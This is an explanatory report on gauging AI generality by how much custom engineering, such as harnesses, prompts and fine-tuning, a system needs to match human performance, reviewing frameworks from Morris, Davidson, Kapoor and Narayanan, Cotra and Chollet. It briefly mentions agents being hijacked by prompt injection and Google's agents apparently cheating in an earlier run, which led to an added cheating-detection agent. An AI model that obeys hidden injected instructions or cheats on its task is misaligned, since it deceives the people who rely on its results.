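# Measuring AI generality by the custom engineering needed to reach human performance

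## What the measure is and why a score alone is not enough

An AI model can fail a task when used as released, then do the same task as well as people do once somebody has written the right prompt, tools or code for it. "Model" here means the trained network itself, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which may be identical in both cases. The difference is the work people have put in around it, and a test score doesn't show how much work that was.

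One way to measure how general an AI system is is by how much task-specific engineering people must add before it reaches human performance on many different tasks. The less they must add, the more general the system. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of whether models can write their own supporting software, starts from nearly the same idea, that a generally intelligent system picks up new skills efficiently, without people having to rebuild the software around it each time.

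### The basic terms

*Generality* is how wide a range of tasks a system can do well, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. It comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an explainer on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue, a chess computer that could not even play checkers, with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess and excel at Atari video games. The explainer also acknowledges that no mature formal theory of generality exists, so anyone who wants to put a number on it has to make some choices.

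To illustrate the other terms, suppose a firm wants a model to read its suppliers' invoices and enter them in the ledger, a job its clerks now do by hand.

*Custom engineering* is work people do to make a system perform a particular task or kind of task. At this firm, it might be a long prompt that explains which costs belong to which account, or a script that pulls totals from badly scanned pages.

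A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. A bare language model only returns text, so the harness does things like opening an invoice file and writing a line in a ledger. Many people call the same thing a "scaffold", and usage varies enough that Hugging Face has a guide to the terms, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). This report uses "harness" throughout. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and notes that testing an "agent", meaning a model that acts over many steps, tests the model and the harness together.

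A *task-specific harness* is designed with knowledge of the task under test, as when a programmer writes the page layouts of the firm's forty suppliers into the code. A *general-purpose harness* isn't designed for any particular task, and people use it unchanged across tasks. Claude Code, which Anthropic calls a flexible harness, would be an example if the firm gave it the folder of invoices without customizing it.

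François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, draws the line in much the same place in remarks that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built to beat a test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that were not developed for the test and that all the model provider's customers can switch on. The choice between permitted harnesses can still change a score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one general harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

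*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on examples of a task. The firm might train the model on ten thousand invoices that its clerks have already entered. Fine-tuning is custom engineering, even though it changes the model itself and may not show in the prompt or the harness.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model reported faults from popular Python projects and runs each project's own tests on the repair. *Held-out tasks* are test tasks that the testers keep from the people who build and set up the system. A firm automating invoice entry might withhold two hundred invoices until the prompt is finished. Otherwise, it could not tell whether the system handles invoices in general or only the ones the prompt's author used. The *human baseline* is the measured human result with which testers compare the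 system's result, such as the share of invoices that the firm's median clerk enters correctly.

### The measure and its four parts

For each task in a fixed set, the measure is the least custom engineering needed to bring the system up to a fixed human baseline for that task.

The measure uses the least work needed because people can waste any amount of labour on a system that never needed it. This makes measurement harder, because testers can observe only the least work that anybody has found sufficient so far. That amount is an upper limit on the true figure, and a better prompt may later lower it. Looking for that prompt is part of *elicitation*, the search for the prompts, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. On some tasks the search may find nothing that works. The accurate entry is then "not reached", since nobody knows whether another month of work would have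 succeeded.

The measure has four working parts, and someone has to settle each of them before two systems can be compared.

Measuring custom engineering effort requires a unit and a starting point. The unit could be engineers' hours, lines of code, worked examples or money, but these do not convert neatly into one another. The starting point determines which work counts. If the model's maker trained it on a million invoices before release, a firm that uses it to process invoices adds almost nothing, and the system looks general because the maker's earlier work is left out.

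Setting the human baseline requires testing people, and a clerk with ten years in accounts sets a very different target from a passer-by. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks), criticises existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, so human baselines are weaker than one might expect.

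The result also depends on the choice of tasks. A bookkeeping program would look more general if tested on ten varieties of bookkeeping than on ten jobs from different trades. Finally, the testers need a rule for combining the separate results into one verdict. They could take an average or use an *effort curve*, which gives the share of tasks on which the system reaches the human baseline for each amount of engineering allowed per task.

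An ordinary benchmark score also depends on engineering, but it doesn't include a measure of that engineering. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that evaluations also measure less visible choices about settings, harness design and prompting. OpenAI had an interest in making this point, since it scored higher under its own settings than under the official ones, but the point is right. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a study of agents that select training data, found that the same model produced plans with a weak harness and working procedures with a strong one, so it could be mistaken for two different systems.

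The study distinguishes open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, from tasks with a detailed harness, which test whether it can carry out and adapt a method that someone else supplied. Both abilities are worth measuring, but a score of 90% could come from either kind of task, which I think is the best short reason to distrust a bare score.

### Measures that count mastered tasks

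Most attempts to grade generality measure breadth and leave out the engineering. The best known is the Levels of AGI framework, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It separates performance (depth), which is how a system compares with people on a given task, from generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

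Performance has five grades above "No AI". An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group is people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Breadth has two categories, "Narrow" for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and "General" for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks those are and what share a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably short of 100%.

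Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on this scheme but argue that generality is a matter of degree. They replace its two columns with a null level and five graded levels, and place four existing systems on the scale.

| Level | What the system masters | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None of the four |
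| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None of the four |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None of the four |

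Lassiter and Bent (2026) set the two schemes side by side as five gradations of generality each in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents. This is slightly inaccurate, since the five grades in the Levels of AGI measure performance. The objection about degrees also applies more to the two-column table than to the definition behind it, because a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower.

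AlphaGo is hard to place on this scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it on the lowest level above zero because it plays only Go. If Anyone Builds It uses it as an example of greater generality because a variant of the same algorithm mastered chess and Atari games. The finished Go player is narrow, but developers can apply the method behind it to a new game by training a fresh player, which takes far less work than writing a chess program by hand and then starting again for Go. A scale based on mastered tasks doesn't measure that difference in work.

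Both schemes come close to measuring custom engineering. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as an "Expert" narrow system, but say it may be only "Competent" in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that get the best results. Writing those prompts is a form of custom engineering, and skilled prompt writers sell theirs on online marketplaces. Morris and colleagues suggest testing systems in conditions closer to ordinary use, which would change the performance grade but would still not count the prompt writer's work. Their requirement that a general system can learn new skills comes closer, since a system that learns a job by itself needs less help with it, but their scheme treats learning as another skill to be graded.

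Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that agents built on the same model may have hugely different profiles depending on their tools and harness. Their levels therefore describe a model and its harness together, whether the harness took an afternoon or a year to build.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, with a refinement that accounts for how its success declines as the tasks get harder. This replaces levels with a continuous scale, which is an improvement, but it takes the performance on each task as given and does not account for the engineering needed to obtain it.

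### Two systems and ten tasks

Suppose two systems, A and B, both match the human baseline on ten tasks as different as entering invoices, drafting a tenancy contract and planning a hospital rota. A does so as delivered, given only the description of each task that a new employee would get. For B, an engineer spent a month on each task, ten months in all, writing prompts and tools and adjusting them until the results were good enough.

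If these ten tasks are the test, A and B have the same generality level. If they also perform equally well on each task, they get the same grade under the Levels of AGI and the same expected performance. Under the measure that counts engineering, A's result is no engineering time on each task and B's is a month on each.

For some purposes B is no worse. A firm that has exactly those ten jobs, and has already paid for the ten months, may have no reason to prefer A. It might even do better with B. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, notes that specialised harnesses can raise peak performance but transfer less well and perhaps fit the quirks of one benchmark. The survey recommends a general base with a small adapter for each field. If an engineer worked that way on B, the tenth task might take only a few days, and a flat month per task would then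 overstate the work B needs.

A defender of breadth counts could reasonably reply that both systems can be given an eleventh task for which nobody has prepared. If A manages it and B does not, the count separates them without measuring anybody's labour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, takes roughly this approach. It treats general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for, and it reserves private games for the official scores.

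The reply works only because the tester forbids preparation, which sets the allowed custom engineering to zero. If the tester allowed a month of it, B might well pass the eleventh task as it passed the others. A count of mastered tasks therefore always assumes some engineering budget, even if unstated, and can change with that budget. With no engineering allowed, A masters ten of the original tasks and B masters none, assuming it fails each of them as delivered, but with a month per task both master ten.

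## Proposals that count the effort to reach human level

People who include engineering effort in their account of generality mostly wanted to forecast how fast AI will change the economy. They reason that a system that firms can use with little preparation should spread faster than one that needs months of preparation for each job.

### The ladder of generality

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the plainest version. It argues that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and describes progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality". Each rung rests on the ones below it and reduces the effort a programmer needs to make a computer perform a new task. It also increases the number of tasks that a given amount of effort can cover. Both effects correspond to the same rise in the effort curve, which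 plots the share of tasks covered against effort.

For the firm that wants its invoices entered in a ledger, the rungs would work out like this:

| Rung | Work it removes | Work the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose machines | Some of the clerks' manual work | Have somebody build a machine for this one job |
| Programmable computers | Building new hardware | Write out the rules for reading an invoice as a program |
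| Machine learning | Writing the rules | Collect labelled examples and choose which features of a page the program should use |
| Deep learning | Choosing the features | Collect many examples and train a neural network on them |
| Pretrained models | Training a network from scratch | Fine-tune a model that already handles text and images, on fewer examples |
| Instruction-tuned models | Collecting examples, for many tasks | Describe the job in words |

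Instruction-tuned models are pretrained models that developers have trained further to follow requests in ordinary language, as ChatGPT does. Games show how little custom engineering some tasks can require. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, can become better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Kapoor and Narayanan note that it needs "little more than a description of the game" and enough computing power.

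The ladder counts only the work of the person who has a new task. The top two rungs take the firm so little work largely because the model's maker has already gathered the text, paid for the training and hired people to write and rate answers. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, by contrast, takes into account what a system's makers built in. Kapoor and Narayanan also give no unit for effort. This matters little when they compare a hand-written program with a sentence typed into a chatbot, but it would matter in a comparison of two rival chatbots.

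I think a bigger gap is that the ladder has no human baseline, so to "perform a new task" could mean performing it badly. With a new rung, a rough version of an application can take almost no effort to build, while a version good enough to rely on still takes years. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this and say the trend of falling effort holds only for some kinds of task. Developers improved self-driving cars in a loop that resembled AlphaZero's self-play, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so produce better data. AlphaZero's loop took hours, but the cars' loop took decades because developers could not let an unsafe car practise freely on public roads.

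They also warn that nobody knows how many rungs the ladder has. Once researchers in the 1950s had programmable computers, they thought general AI was close. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. Several more rungs followed, and what looks like the last one today may also turn out to be several. The ladder can therefore rank methods by generality, but nobody can use it to measure how close AI is to needing no custom engineering.

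### Tasks that AI can "readily" perform

Forecasters need a cut-off, and Tom Davidson gives one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a study he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can automate a fifth of mental work to AI that can automate all of it.

In his definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if it meets two conditions:

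1. Organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI performs the task in practice.
2. They could make these changes within one year if they made them one of their priorities.

Under the definition in Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*, an AI cannot readily perform a task if it could do so in principle, but only after people had put a lot of work into restructuring workflows and generating suitable inputs.

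Davidson then adds up tasks, weighting each by what people earned from it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay people earn

If invoice entry accounted for 0.2% of all pay, an AI that could readily do it would add 0.2 percentage points to Davidson's measure, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform. A task counts as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or does it with the brain. This measure corresponds to one point on a weighted effort curve, where the effort allowed is whatever is profitable and takes under a year.

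He distinguishes performing tasks from automating them, which also requires enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker it would replace. In 2023 he thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. World output was then about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to labour, so automating 1% of the work should have been worth about $0.5 trillion a year, but estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. In his simulations, the median time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them was about three years. A tenth of the runs took under ten months, and a tenth took over twelve years.

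Davidson's cut-off is clearer than anything on the ladder, but it doesn't set a fixed amount of engineering, because profit depends on how much people earn from the task. Suppose it takes $2 million of engineering to make an AI grade a rare kind of gemstone. If two people in the world do that job, for $50,000 a year each, the work would take twenty years to pay for itself even if the AI cost nothing to run, and no sensible firm would start. If a thousand people did it at the same pay, it would take about two weeks. So by Davidson's cut-off, AI can readily grade the gemstones only in the second case, though the AI, the task and the engineering are the same in both.

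The one-year limit is similarly loose. It restricts calendar time but not headcount, so a project with five hundred engineers qualifies if it finishes within a year and is profitable. Davidson also writes, more informally, that "only a relatively small amount of work" should be necessary, which is a stricter standard than his two conditions.

By Davidson's test, systems A and B from the earlier example score the same as long as each of the ten jobs pays enough to justify a month of engineering. A collection of ten narrow programs would also score the same, because Davidson counts what all AI systems can do together and allows his "AGI" to be many systems. That suits an economic forecast, since an employer doesn't care whether one program or ten replaced its clerks, but it makes the percentage a poor measure of how general any single system is.

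He also acknowledges that his quantities are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". Measuring the share directly would require breaking the economy into its smallest tasks and estimating, for each one, the cost of a year of engineering that nobody has yet tried.

### An assistant that works out of the box

The simplest way to avoid measuring custom engineering is to forbid it. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan discussed a test of this kind in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it.

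Narayanan said that this would "definitely be a big shift" for him. He recalled that when OpenAI released GPT-4, everyone expected such agents within a week, but developers then ran into several obstacles. Agents were capable but unreliable, lacked context, and were expensive to run. Attackers could also hijack them with instructions hidden in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. If developers overcame all of these obstacles within a year or two, even for one application, he would significantly change his evaluation.

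Cotra and Narayanan partly disagreed about why set-up is necessary. Cotra described firms building narrow products with a lot of code for edge cases, the unusual situations that break a simple program. Narayanan mostly agreed, but he did not think programmers would always have to write that code by hand. A system could learn to handle edge cases, though this takes time and often has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks.

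His correction shows a problem with the idea of "out of the box". A firm might install an assistant without writing any code, then spend six months correcting its mistakes until it worked. Those six months are task-specific preparation, just as an engineer's customisation would be, but a measure that counts only prompts and code would record no effort.

Cotra thought that most of this learning could take place elsewhere. AI companies can collect practice data cheaply from games, code and simulated environments, and she expected them to try to make the skills transfer to areas where data is scarce. She suggested that a system with 10 million rounds of practice on video games might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. The figures are illustrative, but they imply that transfer could cut the data needed for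 each new job a thousandfold.

Cotra suspected that AI systems were unreliable because they lacked a few general abilities, chiefly noticing their own errors and learning from little data. If those abilities reached human level, reliability might improve in every application at once. Many people assume instead that developers must laboriously improve it for each application separately.

Narayanan thought this was possible but unlikely. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make the agents of the time reliable, and he believed that much of the learning had to come from deployment. He said the best evidence against his view would be a real-world skill that developers had built purely or mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

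He would also have found it "super convincing" if a small engineering team had built an agent reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, even one too slow and expensive to sell. This test is easier to pass than the assistant test because the team can work on a single application. System B could pass it, but only a system like A could pass the assistant test. Together, the tests distinguish between two explanations for the lack of useful agents in 2025. Either nobody could make agents reliable at any price, or somebody could, but only for one job at a time.

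Products that nominally fit Cotra's description appeared quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for its user and asks permission before it buys anything. By 2026 the strongest evidence came from software. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods, with little or no help and without getting stuck.

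That post was prompted by Google's report that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Halfway through its account, Google disclosed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had also set up a harness with specialised roles for the agents, including one that detected cheating, and had added anti-cheating measures after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run. Google did not say how many attempts the prompt took, or whether anybody restarted or fixed anything during the final run. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues could not tell whether the harness would do as well on other complex software. Google reported the exact cost of running the agents but not the amount of human work that came before, which matters more for judging generality.

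By late 2026, results on the capability part of the test largely support Cotra's view in software, where developers can test programs automatically and undo most mistakes easily. It is less clear whether models reached that capability without set-up, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 still depended heavily on the choice of harness. Errands that involve a user's money and private correspondence are harder, because the harm from a mistake can exceed the value of the errand.

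### From set-up effort to speed of adoption

Cotra wanted to know about set-up because people might get little warning of AI's harms. She placed AI development on a spectrum from inventing one brilliant algorithm in a basement to gathering billions of data points for each specific job. She said she would like the world to be far towards the data-heavy end, since harms would then show up first in smaller forms and people could respond to them. Davidson similarly reasons that if AI capabilities rise quickly, governments and researchers have less time to act on early signs of danger.

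Both concerns assume that systems that take little effort to set up will spread quickly, and there is some good evidence for this. Users at first had to pick OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, from a menu. According to a September 2025 guide in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, hardly anyone was using these models nearly a year after their release. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which selected the right model automatically, and use rose dramatically. If having to pick a model from a menu can limit use that much, needing a month of engineering surely can too.

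Chatbots also show the limits of the inference. Almost nobody needs an engineer to start using one, and they spread very fast. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that 40% of US adults use generative AI and that they use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of work hours. These figures describe an earlier generation of tools, and agents may have raised them since. Still, they show that a tool can be easy to set up and gain many users while most work is done without it.

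Some of the other barriers are also forms of set-up. Reliability is one if the human baseline includes it. If testers require a system to make no more mistakes than the firm's median clerk, the checks and retries that an engineer adds to meet that standard count as custom engineering. Testers who accept one success in three attempts will record low effort for a system that no firm would use. Missing context can also be a form of set-up. A new clerk has to learn that one supplier always sends its invoices twice, so a fair test includes the same briefing for the AI, and any further explanation that only the AI needs counts as custom engineering.

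The harm an error does can't be counted as set-up effort. It depends on the job, not the system, and it determines how much evidence an organisation needs before it trusts a machine. If a firm will accept at most one wrong payment in a thousand, it must watch a system make about 3,000 payments without an error to be 95% sure that the system meets this standard, even if installation took five minutes. Narayanan gave the harm done by errors as a reason why OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, was more useful than a shopping agent. A user can simply discard a bad report but has to return a bad purchase.

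Law, habit and the structure of organisations add delays that better technology may not shorten. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, a system could match humans on every task with no set-up and still not take over the job.

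Davidson distinguishes how fast capabilities improve from how fast their effects arrive, says that either can be faster than the other, and leaves deployment lags out of his model. His "readily" therefore describes what organisations could do within a year if they tried, though some won't.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a system that is expensive to set up can still spread quickly if the set-up is done only once. A company that spends five years and a billion dollars teaching a car to drive can copy the software to every car of the same model overnight. But if each customer needs its own engineers, the cost recurs with every sale. OpenAI employs "forward deployed engineers" who work on customers' premises, and some have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on personalised advice about spraying pesticide. A forecaster would want to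 separate the work done once per task from the work repeated for every adopter, which neither the ladder nor Davidson's definition does.

Set-up effort best predicts how quickly AI is adopted where other barriers are low. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A phishing campaign needs no regulatory approval, and a criminal who sends a million emails loses little if the system botches half of them. Cotra similarly argues that AI companies could apply their systems to their own research long before hospitals or law firms adopt them. For attackers and AI companies, the time needed to get a system working may be most of the delay.

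## Chollet's formula: charging for built-in knowledge and training

Kapoor and Narayanan's ladder and Davidson's cut-off both count only the work done after a finished model reaches someone who wants to use it for a task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a measure that also counts the makers' earlier work against the system. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with and the practice it had. The paper introduced the puzzles that later became ARC-AGI-1. Chollet objected that the AI systems of the day could not take on a new task without a lot of work by researchers, which is also the reason for counting custom engineering.

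### Two ways to buy a skill

A person who plays chess very well is almost certainly intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using some general ability that would also have worked for other tasks. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine, because its builders may have put the skill in directly.

An engineer can look at a puzzle from an IQ test, work out how to solve it and write the method into a program. The program then solves puzzles of that kind, but the engineer did all the thinking. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which somebody has written a proof.

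Builders can also raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores every situation from its training with a good response, and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. The table barely generalizes, and adding entries doesn't change that. It could still master any video game for which somebody can generate unlimited play, because with enough entries there is always a close match. His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players of Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of it becoming available to the public, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

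Chollet therefore separates the "intelligent system", which turns practice into ability, from the "skill program" it produces. A training algorithm for games is an intelligent system, and the network it trains to play one game is a skill program. In AlphaGo's case, the finished Go player is a skill program, and the training method behind it is the system to evaluate. Chollet did not rate that method highly, since in 2019 he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

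### Counting the engineer as part of the system

Researchers usually test whether a program generalizes by running it on examples held back from its training. Chollet calls this *system-centric generalization* because it considers only the system's own experience. He contrasts it with *developer-aware generalization*, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

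Suppose a programmer hard-codes the invoice layouts of a firm's forty suppliers into a program that reads invoices. Next month's invoices from those suppliers are all new to the program, so it generalizes well by the system-centric standard. But the programmer has already seen every layout, so only an invoice from a new supplier would test the program on one the programmer did not foresee.

Chollet points out that the two standards become the same if the developer counts as part of the system. This is probably the simplest way to see why a measure of generality has to account for the engineer's work. Otherwise, any amount of human problem-solving can be counted as the machine's own.

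For the same reason, he has a low opinion of broad test batteries such as GLUE, a collection of language tests. Developers know all of GLUE's tasks in advance and can prepare for each, so it would remain a test of skill even with more tasks of this sort. The comparison of systems A and B on ten jobs would have the same defect if the builders of either system had seen the list of jobs beforehand.

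Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game has none, since it never meets any uncertainty.
- An image classifier that tells new pictures of cats from new pictures of dogs has local generalization.
- Broad generalization would take something like a robot that can enter a strange kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he credited only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, with it.

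### The formula

Chollet gives two versions of his formula. The one below is for systems that need only reach a set level of skill on each task, which matches the idea of a fixed human baseline.

I = Avg over tasks T in the scope [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C ( P_C · GD ÷ (P + E) ) ]

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intelligence | The system's score over the chosen scope |
| Scope | Scope | The set of tasks over which the tester takes the average |
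| θ_T | Skill threshold | The level of skill that counts as solving task T |
| ω_T | Task value | How much the tester values solving task T, on a scale that makes unlike tasks comparable |
| C | Curriculum | One possible course of training, with its situations, responses and feedback |
| P_C | Probability of C | How likely it is that training takes that course |
| GD | Generalization difficulty | How far the task goes beyond what training and built-in knowledge supply |
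| P | Priors | How much of the solution the system starts with |
| E | Experience | How much relevant new information the system receives in training |

For a single task, the formula multiplies skill by generalization difficulty and divides the result by priors plus experience. It counts only the courses of training that bring the system up to the skill threshold, so a system that reaches the threshold in half of its training runs gets half the credit, other things being equal. The tester chooses the scope of tasks, the thresholds and the value of each task, so two testers can reasonably get different results for the same system.

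To define GD, P and E, Chollet needs a way to measure knowledge, which he takes from algorithmic information theory. The complexity of a string of symbols, written H(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to be about as long as the list of results. H(s | k) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given k. If k contains most of s, H(s | k) is small.

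Now take the shortest program that reaches the skill threshold on a task, and call it the solution. The priors are the share of it that the system's starting state supplies:

P = [ H(solution) − H(solution | initial system) ] ÷ H(solution)

Knowledge irrelevant to a task barely lowers a system's score under Chollet's formula. For example, an invoice reader that knows the rules of cricket has almost the same priors for invoice entry as one that doesn't.

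Experience adds up what each step of training could have taught:

E = Σ over steps [ H(solution | system) − H(solution | system, new data) ] ÷ H(solution)

Each bracket is how much a perfect learner, starting from the system's current knowledge, could have reduced its uncertainty with the new data. Repetition adds nothing once the system has absorbed the lesson. If a fast learner has everything it needs after ten steps and a slow one needs ninety more, the formula counts ten steps for the fast learner and all hundred for the slow one.

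Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after training:

GD = H(solution | training solution, initial system) ÷ H(solution)

The "training solution" is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet's prose describes GD as the share of the solution that this program and the initial system "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. The formula does fit his other description of GD, as the amount of editing the training solution needs before it works on the real task.

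Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest program that fits the training data does poorly on new data. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. The training data has a point at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on a new point at −0.1 whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right.

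### Equal skill, different priors

Suppose the shortest solution for invoice entry is 1,000 bits long, and two systems learn the job to the standard of the firm's median clerk. The lean system starts with 200 bits of the solution, perhaps a general ability to read tables. The preloaded system starts with 700 because an engineer has built in the suppliers' invoice layouts.

Both then receive 800 bits of relevant lessons. This can exceed the 300 bits the preloaded system lacked if that system learns slowly and needs to see lessons several times. For simplicity, θ and ω both equal 1, and each system has only one possible course of training. The values of GD are also made up.

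| | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean system | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Preloaded system | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The two systems would score equally on a test of skill, but the lean one scores six times as high under the formula. The preloaded system's larger denominator accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of four comes from GD, which also depends on the initial system, so built-in knowledge lowers the score through both terms.

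If the engineer writes in the whole solution, GD falls to zero and so does the score. Chollet intends this, since a system that can already do the task has nothing to learn. But it means his measure can conflict with a count of custom engineering. System A did ten jobs as delivered, which is the best possible result on the engineering count. Under Chollet's formula, A could score zero on all ten if its makers had built those jobs in, or very well if it worked each one out from the briefing a new employee would get.

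### Bits of knowledge are not hours of work

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find H, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, for every string. Writing a program that prints a string shows that H is at most that program's length, but it usually doesn't rule out a shorter one.

The least engineering known to be enough for a task is likewise an upper limit on what the task needs, but estimates of Chollet's quantities can be wrong in either direction, because each is a ratio of two program lengths for which we only have upper limits. Changing the programming language can also change each length by up to a constant. The constant hardly matters for enormous programs, but it could be most of the total for a solution of 1,000 bits.

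Even a perfect calculation would give an answer in bits, and bits are a poor measure of labour. A mail-order pharmacy, for example, might want a system that works out each patient's dose and addresses the parcel. The dosing rule might take fifty bits to write down but have taken researchers a five-year trial to find. The table of postcodes takes millions of bits, but a programmer can download it in a minute. The postcodes would therefore account for almost all of the measured priors, even though almost all of the work went into the dosing rule.

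Chollet called it "generally impractical" to quantify priors fully and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. ARC, the test he published with the formula, holds the hard-to-measure terms fixed. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and draw the missing grid.

That fixes the experience available on each puzzle. The only prior knowledge ARC assumes is what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of expectations about objects, goals, numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private to stop developers from building solutions into their systems.

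*ARC-AGI-3* uses program length directly in a rough check that its games differ from one another. The designers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end.

This is a low bar. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest solution to the harder one, which is at least half of the combined length. If every program were as short as possible, the check would therefore catch only pairs of games that share a shortest solution. In practice, people write longer programs than necessary, so the check probably catches a few more.

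### A version that a computer can run

In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues tried to replace Chollet's quantities with ones a computer can calculate. They limited themselves to small automation jobs, such as running a Google search, and required every solution to be a flow chart of ready-made blocks. They could then compare two solutions by finding the largest piece the charts have in common.

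The resulting distance ranges from 0 for identical charts to 1 for charts that share nothing. "Search Google" and "search Google and save the results to a file" are 0.30 apart, while scheduling a job and playing a YouTube video are 0.96 apart.

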